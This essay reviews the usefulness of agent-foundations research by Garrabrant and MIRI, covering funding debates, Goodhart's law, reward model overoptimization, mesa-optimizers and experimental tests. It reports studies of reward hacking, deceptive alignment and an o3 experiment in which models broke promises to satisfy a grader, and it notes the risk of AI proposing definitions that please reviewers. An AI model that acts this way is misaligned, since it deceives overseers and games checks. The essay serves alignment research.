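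This bet has proved partly right. Developers now train the leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust them using human feedback. But they also make heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward often depends on whether the final answer is right. Nobody has to approve the intermediate steps, on which Dewey's confidence depended.

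He still did not recommend giving up on agent foundations. He thought a 10% chance of significant help was worth some money, particularly as few other funders were interested, and that MIRI was about the right size.

### Soares's reply and the second grant

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought AIXI was a poor test. It had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's on computation and Thomas Bayes's on probability. Bayesian reasoning helps machine-learning researchers see why a method works, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same way.

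Soares also gave an example of a small early choice with lasting consequences. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies such text without checking its length can write past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers have exploited this for decades. Soares feared similar choices in the design of advanced AI. He did not think every flaw would be catastrophic. He thought it more likely that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it.

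The example is better evidence for careful design than for deep theory. Storing the length was already an option in the 1970s and required no new theory of computation. The designers of C also chose the format themselves, whereas nobody chooses the internal format of a neural network's beliefs. Shannon, Turing and Bayes are better evidence that abstract work can transform engineering, but they are among the greatest successes in the history of the subject, so they do not show how often such theories turn out to be useful.

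Soares's side gained support in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the passage as a sign that its funder now thought more highly of its technical output.

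This review weakens Dewey's point about advocates and directly concerns Garrabrant's best-known result. But it is one review, and Open Philanthropy said that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It now thought MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is compatible with Dewey's 10%. It also had a reason for the larger grant unrelated to logical induction, which was that it had by then funded several other groups in the field, so a large sum for MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

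### AlphaGo and the ideal reasoner

Around 2019 Shah claimed that logical induction and updateless decision theory, another idea from agent foundations, have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, or OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. He said that anyone who wants to understand those systems should use ordinary machine-learning ideas. He claimed, with less confidence, that the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems and whatever agent foundations had produced by then.

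Filan accepted the claim about existing systems but thought it proved little. He argued that probability theory and game theory are also idealised, yet have a lot to do with how people build systems like AlphaGo. He thought the important questions were whether the theory of embedded agency can become as successful as those theories, and whether it can then influence engineers more quickly than they did. Shah agreed that such influence would refute his prediction, but said he would be surprised to see it if powerful AI came soon.

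Another participant compared the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, the imaginary heat engine that sets an upper limit on the efficiency of every real one. Shah was unsure whether reasoning has such an ideal. Even if it does, researchers would have to find it, understand it thoroughly and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI without it.

The same participant suggested that advanced systems will resemble ideal agents because departures from the ideal lead to losses. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Shah agreed that advanced AI should avoid losses like this, and that one could then probably describe it as maximising some measure of value. But the measure might be extremely complicated, and the system might never calculate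 it. The description could then be correct but almost useless for understanding how the system works or predicting what it will do next.

Large language models have since overtaken the systems that Shah and Filan were discussing, and they fit both men's arguments. Developers built them without logical induction or factored sets, as Shah would have expected, but with classical theory, as Filan would have expected. A language model's basic training raises the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next, and the standard score for this comes from Shannon's information theory. The score measures how well the model predicts text, not what the model is optimising for, which is what Garrabrant wanted to know about a myopic system.

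## Whether the work has proved useful, can be tested and can arrive in time

Two papers that Garrabrant co-wrote did catch on among machine-learning researchers. One classifies the ways a measure can fail, and the other is about what happens when a trained network has goals of its own. Neither uses logical induction, Cartesian frames or factored sets, so it is unclear how much credit the formal theory deserves for them.

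### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Garrabrant proposed in an essay that this happens in at least four ways. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), David Manheim, who later surveyed the arguments for agent foundations with Rice, then helped turn the essay into a paper. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe these types:

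- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the goal does, someone who scores 20 points above average is typically only 10 points above average in what the measure was meant to capture.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
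- **Causal:** acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades doesn't change what anyone has learned.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Gao and colleagues (2022) used these types to interpret an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model, a second network that has learned from examples which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgments, and then optimised language models against these imperfect copies. The fixed model's scores for the language models' answers rose at first and later fell. Under reinforcement learning, the scores roughly followed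 *d*(α − β log *d*), where α and β are constants fitted to the data and *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far training has moved the language model from its starting point.

If the copies' only fault were well-behaved noise, the judge's score would keep rising with the copy's score, only more slowly. The fall must therefore have another cause, or the noise must be less well-behaved. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the language model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They calculate, under some simplifying assumptions, that splitting the training into *k* stages and training a new reward model on fresh judgments for each would add β*d* log *k* to the final score. This counteracts the extremal failure but does not reduce the effect of the noise. They also warn that the formula may not hold once models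 are capable enough to manipulate the reward model, which theirs were not.

The taxonomy helped to explain this curve, but nobody derived the curve from it. Later mathematical work on the same problem draws on it even less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how often the measure is very badly wrong determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or does harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data and *K* is the limit on how far the model may move. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand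 to a trillion. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the general idea that optimising a proxy can backfire, but derive their result from information theory. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also cites Manheim and Garrabrant only to label the phenomenon.

### Networks with goals of their own

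The other paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), lists Garrabrant last of five authors, so it is hard to say how much of it is his. It describes training as a search for parameters that score well. The trained network might also search, going through possible plans and picking those that score well by some standard represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. That standard may differ from the one the developers used in training, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the two match. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training standard match what the developers want.

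In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors. The two agents behave differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red. They worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands the training standard and satisfies it only as a means to some other goal.

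Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on what goes on inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Finding out whether training can produce a searcher therefore requires looking inside a network, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and nobody programmed it to plan ahead. They identified 59 internal channels that store its plans. For example, high activity in one channel at a given square means that a box on that square will go left. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they erased only a random 37 of the plan channels, to make the groups equal in size, the drop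 was still 41.3%.

The network builds its plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it retracts a path that runs into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found signs of such a search. A search of this kind comes close to the 2019 definition, which also requires an explicit standard by which the network ranks its options. The Sokoban results do not show that the network has a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

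There is other evidence for mismatched goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward, the same kind of mismatch as in the red door example. They wanted to know whether a language model does what its developers want or what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two normally coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

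The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completion. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

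That is strong evidence for the kind of mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues feared, at least in models without safety training. It doesn't establish deceptive alignment, because the test cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as a final goal from one that pursues it as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues measure how behaviour changes with beliefs and do not look for a search inside the network, so their work addresses the 2019 concern without using the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

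### How much credit the theory deserves

Both papers are good examples of what Rice and Manheim call deconfusion. People who work on real networks used a distinction from these papers without needing further theory to apply it. This counters the view that Garrabrant has contributed nothing to prosaic alignment.

It supports the formal work much less. The Goodhart paper has a line or two of algebra for each type and no theorems, and the 2019 paper presents its central ideas through definitions and examples in ordinary prose. Readers can follow both without knowing logical induction.

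A defender could reply, with some justification, that the informal ideas came out of the formal programme. Demski and Garrabrant use the four Goodhart types in "Embedded Agency" to explain why it is hard to give a successor the right goals, and their problem of subsystem alignment is close to inner alignment. So the programme's list of questions seems to have been a good one. But thinking hard about those questions may have been enough to produce the useful ideas, and nobody can say whether the same people would have had fewer of them if they had proved fewer theorems. Neither paper answers Dewey's complaint that no complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone with a real system.

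### Altair's case against experiments

If these papers can't count as evidence for the formal theory, an obvious alternative is to test it. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote *Agent foundations* in 2025 partly because people kept asking him what experiments he planned. He found it hard even to think of how an experiment would be relevant.

One of his reasons is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Existing AI models are no substitute, in his view, because they don't display what he is trying to understand. He also thinks more data would not help, because people already know the laws that govern AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, but don't understand what follows from them. A chemist, by contrast, could not have guessed the laws of matter without experiments.

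Altair's model is the theory of computation. Archimedes could not have worked it out, because he had never seen anything like a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, the 19th century, could have worked it out without knowing about transistors, if they had believed the world depended on it. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

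One commenter questioned Altair's description of Alan Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Turing's 1936 theory was a tool for settling a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he wasn't very confident on the point. The correction barely weakens his argument, since the theory needed no experiments even if it turned out useful by accident.

The longest reply criticized the choice of example. The critic wrote that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, the critic argued, and Altair had assumed that agency is like computation without showing it. Another commenter answered that many basic scientific concepts began with pure thought, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity, and that most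 experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that observation eliminates the failures, while someone who never checks a theory against the world can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely.

The critic also pointed out that there are agents to study already. Humans are generally intelligent and act on goals some of the time, and current AI models are easy to question. It is unclear how well either can be described as an agent, and data would help answer that. If a theory of agency implies nothing about humans or present models, it is hard to see why it should hold for the first powerful AI.

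This last point is the strongest in the exchange. Altair could say that his theory applies only above some level of capability, but then he would need reasons to expect such a threshold and to think that the first dangerous systems will be above it.

A different critic compared the field to string theory, which is hard to test because its distinctive effects occur at energies far beyond any experiment. The critic argued that agent foundations is also beyond the reach of experiment, because it studies idealised superintelligence. Altair denied that this was his subject. He wants a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions "about current and near-future systems". Elsewhere in the discussion, he explained that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are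 realistic, and that after a little over three years he had no theory ready to check and might need a few more years.

The clarification makes his position more reasonable but weakens the original argument. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, those systems must display at least some of what the theory is about, and looking at them now could help him choose between assumptions. His remaining claim is that it is too early for experiments to be worth the effort. That may well be right for a theory at Altair's stage, but it is a weaker defence of logical induction, which has been a finished theory since 2016.

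### A prediction about language models

The critic who had raised string theory asked for a testable prediction. A defender cited their own earlier prediction that language models would be reasonably good at Solomonoff induction without any special training, and pointed to an experiment by Cole Wyeth, who had written with Hutter about AIXI's failures as an embedded agent. The prediction concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed.

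Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to predict the output of a random computer program. Wyeth therefore collected 10,000 outputs of random programs, as strings of 0s and 1s, for *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (2025). He used a program sampler from Google DeepMind, where Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues had trained networks on this type of data for *Learning Universal Predictors*. Wyeth gave the strings to several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and scored their predictions of each next digit. He compared them with a network trained for the task and with Markov models, which predict each digit by counting what usually follows the last few.

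The specially trained network did best, but not by much. GPT-2 easily beat the Markov models. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, which is some evidence against the idea that language models get closer to the ideal as they improve. Wyeth had spent a week on the project, which he intended as an attempt to refute the idea. He concluded that language models might be approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happens to work.

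The defender also mentioned a result in the opposite direction. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained a network on meaningless data and tested it on real text. To make the data, he passed random characters through randomly initialised neural networks, then fed the output through further random networks to give it more structure. After training on about 20 million such sequences and no real data, the network predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than the best Markov model he could fit to the same stretch of text. When Bloem then trained it on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached a given level of performance about a million examples sooner than a network starting from scratch, not counting the 20 million artificial ones.

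It did worse on most of the artificial tests, where the Markov model usually won. One test it failed to solve had six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order, so half of the text was completely predictable. A good approximation of Solomonoff induction would have solved it easily.

The prediction could have failed, but it was not very risky. Any system that can pick up patterns too long or complicated for a Markov model would pass Wyeth's test, and people knew that language models could do this. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives theoretical arguments for the connection, but theory alone cannot show that the connection explains what a trained model does.

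This has little bearing on Garrabrant's work, because Solomonoff induction is decades older and deals with predicting data, not with unproved statements. Someone could ask a language model for its probabilities on thousands of unproved statements and check whether simple betting strategies make money from them, but no result could show that the model fails the logical induction criterion. The criterion sets no deadlines, as Rob and Alex complained, so any finite record of probabilities is compatible with it. A fair test would need a version of the criterion with a limit on losses, like the one that follows from the construction in the original paper.

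### MIRI runs out of time

MIRI parted with Garrabrant's team in June 2024. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that the research would be useful in time. MIRI did not give lack of evidence as its reason for the split. Its leaders had first considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding.

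This carries more weight than an outsider's doubts because Soares had been one of the main defenders of the research against Dewey. But it is a judgment about timing, so someone who expects powerful AI to take decades could accept everything in MIRI's statement and still fund the team. MIRI had by then turned to persuading governments to halt the development of frontier AI, and if it succeeded, there would be more time for research like Garrabrant's. Garrabrant continued his work, and "Factored Space Models" appeared later that year.

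Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that short timelines do not devalue long-horizon research. People may not have time to finish a research programme, but they can hand an unfinished one to AI systems that do research much faster. If nobody has started the programme, people will have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgment about what to study.

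Nesov's argument is a good answer to the claim that unfinished work is worthless. It depends on a period when AI systems can continue the research and people can still trust them with it, and nobody knows how long that period will last. The argument also applies to every clearly documented research programme, so it gives no reason to prefer Garrabrant's to the others.

### Theorems and definitions

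AI systems can now prove major theorems, which makes half of Nesov's scenario much more plausible. Several open questions from Garrabrant's work look suitable for these systems, such as how a logical inductor behaves when simpler traders come first, or what happens to the fundamental theorem when factored sets have symmetries. Such questions may have stayed open for years mainly because few people were working on them.

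In agent foundations, deciding what to prove theorems about is harder than proving them. Garrabrant moved from Cartesian frames to factored sets because he was dissatisfied with a definition, not because he was stuck on a proof. Altair likewise writes that researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones".

Fast proofs would help with this indirectly, by showing a researcher within hours what a proposed definition implies. An AI system could find many oddities like the one Filan questioned in Garrabrant's definition of a subagent. Someone would still have to decide whether they matter, as Garrabrant did with that one.

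A computer can check a proof line by line, but it can't check in the same way whether a definition of agency captures what matters about a trained network. If people leave the choice of definition to an AI system, they will have to judge its proposals by how convincing they are. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest this is dangerous, because a system that has learned to please its grader may offer the definition its reviewers will like best.
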